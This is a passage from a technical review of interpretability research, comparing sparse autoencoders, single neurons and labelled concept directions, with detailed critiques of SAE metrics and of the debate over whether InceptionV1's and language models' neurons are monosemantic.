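Chiaburu and colleagues then used their score to test other metrics. They trained 27 SAEs, one for each combination of three kinds of SAE, three encoders (a vision transformer, DINOv2 and SigLIP, a relative of CLIP) and three datasets. For each SAE they measured reconstruction, the share of active features, several properties of the dictionary, the MonoSemanticity score and the explanation score. Only three pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6. The MonoSemanticity and explanation scores, both meant to measure interpretability, weren't strongly correlated with each other or with any other metric. They conclude that no single metric is enough to verify that an SAE is interpretable unless it includes a comparison with human judgement or known concepts.

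It is unclear how far this applies to well-tuned SAEs, because most of these 27 produce codes that are hardly sparse. The paper's "Sparsity" column gives the share of features that are active, so a higher value means a denser code. Each dictionary has 12,288 features. The scores below are averages over the nine SAEs of each kind.

| SAE | Active features | Number per patch | Explanation score | MonoSemanticity score |
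|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (ReLU with L1 penalty) | 50% | about 6,100 | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK | 20% | about 2,400 | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 100 | 0.35 | 0.006 |

For each embedding, the plain and TopK SAEs activate more features than the embedding has entries (384 or 768). By comparison, Pach and colleagues allowed 20 active features, and the DINOv2 dictionary of Fel and colleagues used eight on average. So many features are active because Chiaburu and colleagues gave the L1 penalty a weight of 10⁻⁵, although they describe 10⁻³ to 10⁻² as usual, and set the TopK limit to a fifth of the dictionary.

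The plain SAEs may not have learned their atoms. The highest cosine similarity between any two atoms is 0.3146 on all three datasets with DINOv2, and 0.2111 on all three with both of the other encoders. Training on birds and training on household objects should give at least slightly different dictionaries, so the atoms most likely stayed at their random starting directions and training changed only how the SAE combines them. By a rough calculation, 12,288 random directions would have a highest similarity of about 0.3 in 384 dimensions and 0.2 in 768, close to the reported values. With thousands of features active at once, even random atoms can reconstruct an embedding well.

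The MonoSemanticity scores are doubtful too, because the paper prints the same faulty formula as Pach and colleagues, which divides by the number of image pairs. If Chiaburu and colleagues computed the score that way, it favors features that are often active. This could explain why the matching-pursuit SAEs, the only sparse ones, have the lowest MonoSemanticity scores and the highest explanation scores.

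Chiaburu and colleagues also introduced a bias by explaining only the 200 features with the highest average activation in each SAE. Features that are active nearly everywhere are the least likely to represent one specific concept.

The experiment shows that good reconstruction is no evidence of readable features, since nearly all of the SAEs explained more than 90% of the variance. It doesn't show whether the metrics would agree for SAEs with 10 or 30 active features. The matching-pursuit SAEs come closest to that range, and their explanation scores, between 0.28 and 0.43, suggest that sparser codes may be easier to explain. But these SAEs also select features differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity.

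### Random networks and random atoms

An explanation score can also be high for a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers.

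The main score comes from fuzzing, a test that takes less compute. A language model reads a feature's explanation and some passages with highlighted words, then judges whether the highlights mark the words on which the feature is active. For the largest model tested, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The scores differed more for the smallest model, where random networks scored lower.

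A random network can produce readable features because the text itself has structure. Each word, or piece of a word, enters the network as its own fixed vector, and random layers preserve much of the difference between these vectors. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that is active only on the word "snow", and the explanation "the word snow" perfectly predicts when that feature is active. When Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector, the scores fell almost to chance.

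Heap and colleagues found that one simple measure did separate trained networks from random ones: the number of different words that activate a feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. The researchers argue that a high average score doesn't prove that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, though they don't rule out that SAEs do.

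These results concern language models, but a similar problem could arise with images. A random vision encoder probably preserves simple properties such as colour, so a readable feature for yellow wouldn't show that the encoder had learned anything. Klotz and colleagues' baseline combines an untrained SAE with a trained encoder, so it measures only what training the SAE adds. Comparing against a random encoder would show the effect of training the encoder.

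Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether an SAE's atoms have to be learned. They began with artificial data, making each data point by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three, although it explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, where some directions were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43%, and BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered between 7% and 9%, nearly all of them common ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance. An SAE can thus reconstruct its inputs fairly well from the wrong atoms, and it is most likely to miss rare concepts.

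Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations from two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, keeping part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. They froze the atoms in one version and the reading directions in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions. The table shows results on Gemma with about 160 active features. The editing score measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

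| SAE | Variance explained (JumpReLU) | Editing score (BatchTopK) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen atoms | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random atoms | 0.58 | about 0.6 |
| Random reading directions | 0.60 | 0.63 |

In an explanation test similar to the one by Bills and colleagues, fully trained features averaged 0.90 and soft-frozen ones 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that existing tests can't prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

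The closest results come from the soft-frozen SAE, which can learn a great deal. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. An atom that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still turn far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 to the concept. The SAE's reading directions are also free to change. The explanation test measures only when a feature is active, which these directions determine. When the reading directions were random, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

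Sparse probing failed to distinguish trained SAEs even from those with completely random atoms. This test selects the single feature that best separates, for example, positive from negative reviews, and trains a classifier on that feature alone. With about 225 active features, SAEs with random atoms and fully trained ones both reached an accuracy of 0.70, and SAEs with random reading directions still reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its nearly 74,000 features will fit a concept by chance. Klotz and colleagues subtract this chance effect. Sparse probing is part of SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for SAEs on language models. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes SAEBench's measures as proxies for whether features align with meaningful concepts. A sparse-probing score is therefore hard to interpret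 without the score of a random SAE of the same size.

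## Reading one network three ways: neurons, labelled directions and sparse features in InceptionV1

Two baselines for a trained SAE are a random SAE and what researchers can learn about the same network without an SAE. InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) is an image classifier that researchers at Google built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet. People have studied it through single neurons, directions learned from labelled examples, and sparse features.

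All three approaches start from the same activations. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a photograph of a zebra gives them activations of 0.9 and 0.3. The first approach interprets each neuron's activation on its own. The second uses labelled pictures to find a direction for a concept. The direction for stripes may be (0.6, 0.8), and its dot product with the activations gives the photograph a stripe score of 0.78. The third uses an SAE, which may have learned an atom at (0.95, 0.32) that rebuilds the photograph's activations with a single weight of 0.95.

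### What activates a neuron

Feature visualisation is one way to study a neuron. It generates an image that activates the neuron strongly, as Le and colleagues did for their face neuron. The method starts from random noise, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise it, and repeats this many times. Without further restrictions, the result is usually a fine pattern that activates the neuron but doesn't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore shift, rotate and rescale the image a little between steps, which favours patterns that still activate the neuron after these changes.

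An image generated to activate a neuron may show only one of the several things that trigger it. In 2017, Olah and colleagues at Google generated several images at once and penalised them for resembling one another. For one neuron in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, the images showed both animal faces and car bodies.

Network Dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues also presented in 2017, replaces the person's judgement with labels. It uses photographs in which people have outlined objects, parts, materials and colours. For each neuron, it marks the places where the activation is in the neuron's top 0.5%. The neuron's score for a concept is the area where these places overlap the concept's outlines, divided by the total area the two cover. If the marked places cover 40 squares of a grid, dogs cover 60, and 20 squares are in both, the score is 20/80, or 0.25. The method names the neuron after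 the concept with the highest score, if that score is above 0.04.

That threshold is low. If a neuron and a concept each cover 100 squares, an overlap of eight squares is enough to pass. Naming a neuron after its best match also hides any other concepts it responds to, so a neuron that responds to both cats and cars would be listed only as a cat detector or a car detector.

Another experiment by Bau, Zhou and colleagues supports reading individual neurons. They randomly rotated the activation space of AlexNet, the network Krizhevsky and colleagues built in 2012. Rotation keeps all the information but makes each new axis a mixture of many neurons. After the rotation, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by about 80%. So single neurons match human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do, even if many neurons match none.

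### Cats, cars and the circuits work

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied how InceptionV1's neurons are connected. They called a group of neurons and the weights between them a circuit. Each weight in a convolutional network has a position, which can make a circuit readable. For instance, a car neuron in layer mixed4c receives positive weights from a window neuron at the top of its field of view and from a wheel neuron at the bottom, which amounts to a rule that a car has windows above wheels.

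The best-studied neurons in the network are the curve detectors in layer mixed3b, each of which responds to curves facing a particular way. Cammarata and colleagues tested them on artificial curves of every orientation and many sizes, and later reproduced the neurons' behaviour with weights set by hand. They found no meaningful second function in these neurons.

Other neurons were harder to explain. The mixed4e neuron that had produced faces and car bodies became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular account of the later work on SAEs, quotes the 2020 description of "one neuron that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs".

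*Zoom In* also gave an example of how this might happen. In the layer after the car neuron, the car feature seemed to spread across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place, so the network could perhaps store both in the same neurons, and a later neuron could recover "car" from their combined activations. The circuits researchers called this superposition.

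If superposition is common, reading one neuron at a time will fail for much of the network. Researchers can instead choose a concept and look for its direction, or have an algorithm look for directions without giving it concepts in advance.

### Stripes and zebras

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced the best-known method of the first kind in 2018. It is called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, and they demonstrated it on InceptionV1 among other networks. To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, it works like this:

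1. A person collects pictures of stripes and random pictures without them, and the network computes activations for both at a chosen layer.
2. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups. The vector v at right angles to its flat boundary, pointing towards the stripes, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, the method calculates the gradient g, which gives the change in the zebra score for a small change in each activation. The dot product g · v is then the change in the zebra score for a small step towards stripes.
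4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive.

Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra photographs have the gradients (1, 0), (0.5, −0.1), (−1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9). Their dot products with v are 0.6, 0.22, −0.2 and 0.84. Three of the four are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

A classifier can also find a boundary between two meaningless sets of pictures, especially in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many sets of random pictures and accept a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. Stripes passed this test for zebras, as did red for fire engines. "Arms" mattered for dumbbells, probably because many photographs of dumbbells show somebody lifting them.

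They also tested the method in a case where they knew the right answer. They printed captions such as "cucumber" onto photographs and trained several networks with different shares of wrong captions, so that some networks could rely on the caption and others had to use the picture. The TCAV scores for "caption" and "picture" matched how much each network's accuracy depended on them. Fifty people used saliency maps, which highlight the most influential pixels, to judge whether the caption or the picture mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

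The TCAV score measures only whether stripes help, not how much. If every dot product were 0.001, the score would be 1, even though stripes would hardly matter. Another problem is that detecting stripes and adding them to an image can require different directions. Suppose that stripes shift the activations by (1, 1), and that brightness varies between pictures and shifts them along (0, 1). A classifier that ignores brightness uses the direction (1, 0), which is right for detecting stripes but not for adding them. An SAE learns separate reading directions and atoms, so it doesn't have to use one vector for both.

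### From linear classifiers to recursive feature machines

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues published a newer way to find labelled directions in *Science* in 2026, in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*. They apply it to language models and multimodal models rather than to InceptionV1. It still starts from examples with and without a concept, but it replaces the linear classifier with a recursive feature machine:

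1. A kernel method, which predicts the label of an example from its similarity to labelled ones, learns to detect the concept from the activations.
2. For each example, the algorithm calculates the gradient g of this prediction. It multiplies each gradient by itself to make a table of all the products of its entries, g gᵀ, and averages these tables.
3. The average table shows which directions affect the prediction most. The algorithm stretches the space along these directions, so that they count for more in measuring similarity, and repeats the process.
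4. At the end, the most influential direction (the table's top eigenvector) is the concept vector.

Squaring the gradients lets the method find directions that a linear classifier misses. For example, if a network represents size along a line from −1 to 1, medium-sized objects lie near 0, between small and large ones, so no single cut-off separates them from the rest. The gradient of a good predictor of "medium-sized" is about +1 on the left and −1 on the right. These gradients average to about zero, but their squares average to about 1, so the method identifies the line. However, moving an activation far enough along that line will turn a medium-sized object into a large one.

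Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues used these vectors to steer models towards hundreds of concepts, and found that larger, newer models were easier to steer. Detectors built on the vectors also spotted false or toxic text better than models asked to judge it directly.

Some concepts still need more than a single direction. Goodfire describes a model that represents a car's position on a hill along a curved path in activation space. When researchers move the activation in a straight line between two positions, the model's output becomes garbled in places, and the car sometimes jumps to a different place.

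Labels make a direction more accurate and give it a name from the start. In Klotz and colleagues' tests, linear classifiers trained on labels detected attributes much better than small groups of SAE features did. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report a similar result for neurons in language models. Neurons selected without labels generally detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered the models about as well as trained methods.

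Researchers can use labelled directions only to test for concepts they choose in advance. For example, someone who suspects that stripes matter for recognising zebras can test this with TCAV in an afternoon. But TCAV would not have revealed that InceptionV1 has neurons for curves unless someone had already thought to collect pictures of curves.

### The missing curve detectors

An SAE doesn't need such a list. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on five early layers of the network, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Each image gives a grid of activation vectors, one per position. She sampled ten positions per image, choosing those with strong activations more often because most positions show plain background and activate little.

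The curve detectors were a good test because so much was already known about them. Gorton measured how the neurons and the SAE features responded to the same artificial curves. Some features closely matched known neurons, but others responded to orientations that fell in gaps between those the neurons detected. Kim, Kim and colleagues later found specialised SAE features for curves in vision transformers too (*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*).

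The word "missing" may overstate what the SAE added here. A curve's orientation varies continuously, like that of the turning car in the discussion of manifolds. If one neuron responds best to curves at 30 degrees and the next to curves at 60 degrees, a curve at 45 degrees activates both about equally. An SAE can learn an atom for this combination, which describes 45-degree curves more conveniently, but the neurons already carried the information.

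The SAEs also split up neurons that seemed to mix concepts. One neuron responded to boundaries, especially those with fur on one side, and its SAE features included a general boundary detector and a separate one for fur. Another neuron, which earlier researchers couldn't classify, split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and fine stripes.

Gorton's most detailed example is a "double curve" neuron, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE mainly split it into three features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both was a mistake, and trained two more SAEs with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

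This fits her suspicion. The penalty shrinks weights in general, so the growth of the single-curve features means they were taking over from the third. If the two curves usually appear separately, describing them with two single-curve features also incurs a smaller penalty. But the network may not use the description with the smaller penalty. Showing that it treats the two curves as separate concepts would require examining what later neurons do with them.

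Gorton calls the study a very early report, and it gives examples without counting how many neurons split cleanly. The SAEs also missed some features. Each InceptionV1 layer has parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and Gorton at first used only one branch from each of the two latest layers she studied. When she trained an SAE on all of mixed3b, even the features most concentrated on that branch, including the curve detectors, had only about 80% of their positive weight there, and many features were spread across several branches.

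### The V-shape

Gorton treated superposition as the likely reason neurons mix concepts. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the original circuits research, rejected this explanation for InceptionV1 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026. He argues that most neurons represent one thing and that researchers had misread the best-known exceptions. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, calls the essay a working hypothesis.

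Cammarata's main example is the cat-and-car neuron. In a passage that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he describes looking at its images again and asking for the first time what one thing they might have in common. His answer was a V-shape, because a cat's face narrows towards the chin and so does the front of a car from some angles. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata counts more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose or outline shared by different kinds of object.

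Neuroscientists have faced the same kind of puzzle. *Faces, Bodies, Spiders, and Radios* (2020) describes a network of brain regions in monkeys whose neurons responded to spiders, helicopters and chairs. The objects seemed to have nothing in common until the researchers noticed that they all have thin protrusions. Smooth, round objects caused almost no response.

Cammarata also reinterprets the car circuit from *Zoom In*. If the circuit stored "car" in superposition, a later neuron would have to recover it from the dog neurons, and he reports that no neuron uses that combination. He regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation, and knows of no other published circuit whose structure suggests superposition.

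Many neurons in the last layers of InceptionV1 still look like arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which made these layers learn badly, and to weak tools for studying them. He retrained the network with later changes designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer then became easy to interpret, compared with almost none before. If this holds up, a shortage of neurons can't fully explain the mixing, because the retrained network has no more neurons and learns from the same images.

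He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in small networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, and that larger networks divided these into specific cars. Under superposition, one would instead expect a small network to pack unrelated concepts together.

He attributes the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalisation", in which a neuron adds related meanings during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had two unrelated meanings.

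### How much of this the critics accept

The essay's most quoted figures come from language models. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that represents one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two poles, each with one main function.

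In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. thezvi warns against comparing the two figures directly, because that project used a different model, different tools and a different standard. A closer comparison uses the same model as the 2023 project, GPT-2 XL. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, so it can't explain the rise from 1.7%, but a looser standard for "one meaning" could explain part of it.

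Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects to this. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata partly concedes the point about definitions, writing in the essay that his percentages depend on where one draws the line and citing a Titanic neuron that is weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. He considers why things share a neuron more important than the exact count.

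His colleagues developed that answer in a companion paper published on 10 November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They study the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and classify a neuron by what it computes rather than by how similar its inputs look. They trace which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output, then group the cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their claim, which is more modest than the essay's title and easier to defend, is only that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that a short description can cover.

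Nanda's other worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, is that one may understand some of what a neuron does without being sure of the whole. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a dangerous role when it is active together with one for socks. The companion paper's figures don't rule this out. When Tigges and colleagues gave another model a neuron's description and replaced the neuron's strong activations with that model's predictions, they recovered 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off. They also found that deleting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the original model's expert layers raised its average error by only 2.9%, but an average can hide a large effect on rare inputs.

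### One broad concept or several

Almost any group of images has something in common, so a person who looks hard enough will find a description. "V-shape" is convincing only if it predicts the neuron's response to images that played no part in suggesting it, and does so better than "cats and cars". The two descriptions disagree about some images:

| Image | If the neuron detects V-shapes | If it detects cat faces and car fronts |
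|---|---|---|
| Cat face that narrows to a V | High | High |
| Cat face edited to look round | Low | High |
| Corner of a pool table | High | Low |
| V drawn in plain lines | High | Low |
| Snail shell | Low | Low |

The response to pool tables supports the V-shape, while the snail shell fits both descriptions. The edited cat would be a stronger test because it changes only the shape, as Klotz and colleagues did with birds' attributes. If cat faces activate the neuron three times as strongly as other equally sharp V-shapes, it also detects something about cats. The cat legs from the 2020 description also need explaining, since a standing cat's legs can be nearly parallel. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V-shape is what they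 share.

Generating the test images automatically doesn't remove the need for such comparisons. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be misleading, because researchers choose the test pictures by intuition. Her team instead lets the neurons' responses guide an image generator. But feature visualisation had already done something similar for InceptionV1, and for years researchers still described the resulting images as cats and cars.

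The companion paper's best-known result comes from an easier test, in which a model that read a neuron's description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. On random photographs, the description "cats and cars" would probably do about as well as "V-shape", because few photographs contain any of the three. The 95% figure is also a poor guide to how well descriptions work for rare concepts in ordinary use. If a neuron is active on 1% of passages, and the model is right 95% of the time both when the neuron is active and when it isn't, only about one in six of the passages it picks will activate the neuron.

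The weights provide another kind of evidence. A neuron that detects V shapes should get its main input from line and corner detectors, whatever the object. If one group of cat-part neurons and a separate group of car-part neurons activate the neuron being studied instead, it has two unrelated functions.

A neuron can also be described by its effect on the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a language-model neuron that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap estimate that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Describing neurons by their effects helps explain how a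 model produces its answer, but one still can't tell from this neuron whether the input is about passwords or the Bible.

Retraining the network from different random starting weights could distinguish the explanations most directly. As Cammarata describes superposition, a network could pack its concepts together in many almost equally good ways, so each retrained network should combine different things, such as cats with cars in one and cats with teapots in another. If V-shaped cats and V-shaped cars keep appearing together, the combination isn't arbitrary. Following neurons through training would also help, since recursive generalisation predicts that each new meaning develops from an existing one.

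We can't settle this question with an SAE. If the SAE divides the neuron into one feature for cat faces and another for car fronts, the cause could be either superposition or feature splitting. The same doubt applies to Gorton's double-curve neuron.

### What a dictionary adds if neurons are readable

SAEs may not be needed to get a sparse description. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately) are as sparse a basis as SAE features. They use the neurons directly to trace how a model reaches its output, which avoids the errors an SAE makes in rebuilding the activations.

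A list of active neurons can be sparse in this sense and still be too long to read. In the companion paper's test, which allowed a 2.9% rise in error, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons available in each layer's chosen experts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. Preserving a model's predictions takes more than describing an input does, but these figures still suggest that a list of a large model's active neurons will be longer than 10 or 20 entries.

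A dictionary can describe an image with fewer active features by combining neurons. Suppose a layer has three neurons, which respond only to V-shapes, fur and metal respectively. A cat gives (1, 1, 0), and a car gives (1, 0, 1). An SAE can learn one atom for each animal or object, and so describe the cat with one weight instead of two. The label "cat" is also more useful than "V-shapes" and "fur" to someone searching a photograph collection.

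But that entry also hides how the network works, because it omits the V-shape that the network computes and uses for both cats and cars. Someone who wants to predict that the network might confuse a fox with a sports car needs the V-shape neuron, but the sparsity penalty makes the SAE less likely to find it. The same tendency made "husky" absorb "dog" in an earlier example. If Cammarata is right, SAEs are better suited to summarising what an image contains than to explaining how InceptionV1 recognises it.

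His argument also doesn't apply to most of the dictionaries trained on CLIP and DINOv2. It concerns neurons whose activations each pass through a nonlinear function separately, which favours aligning concepts with single neurons. The embedding at the end of an encoder is instead a sum of the outputs of many layers. Rotating CLIP's image and caption embeddings together would leave the similarities between them unchanged, so nothing favours position 412 of a CLIP embedding over any other direction. Someone who has only the embedding therefore needs either labels or a learned dictionary to interpret it.
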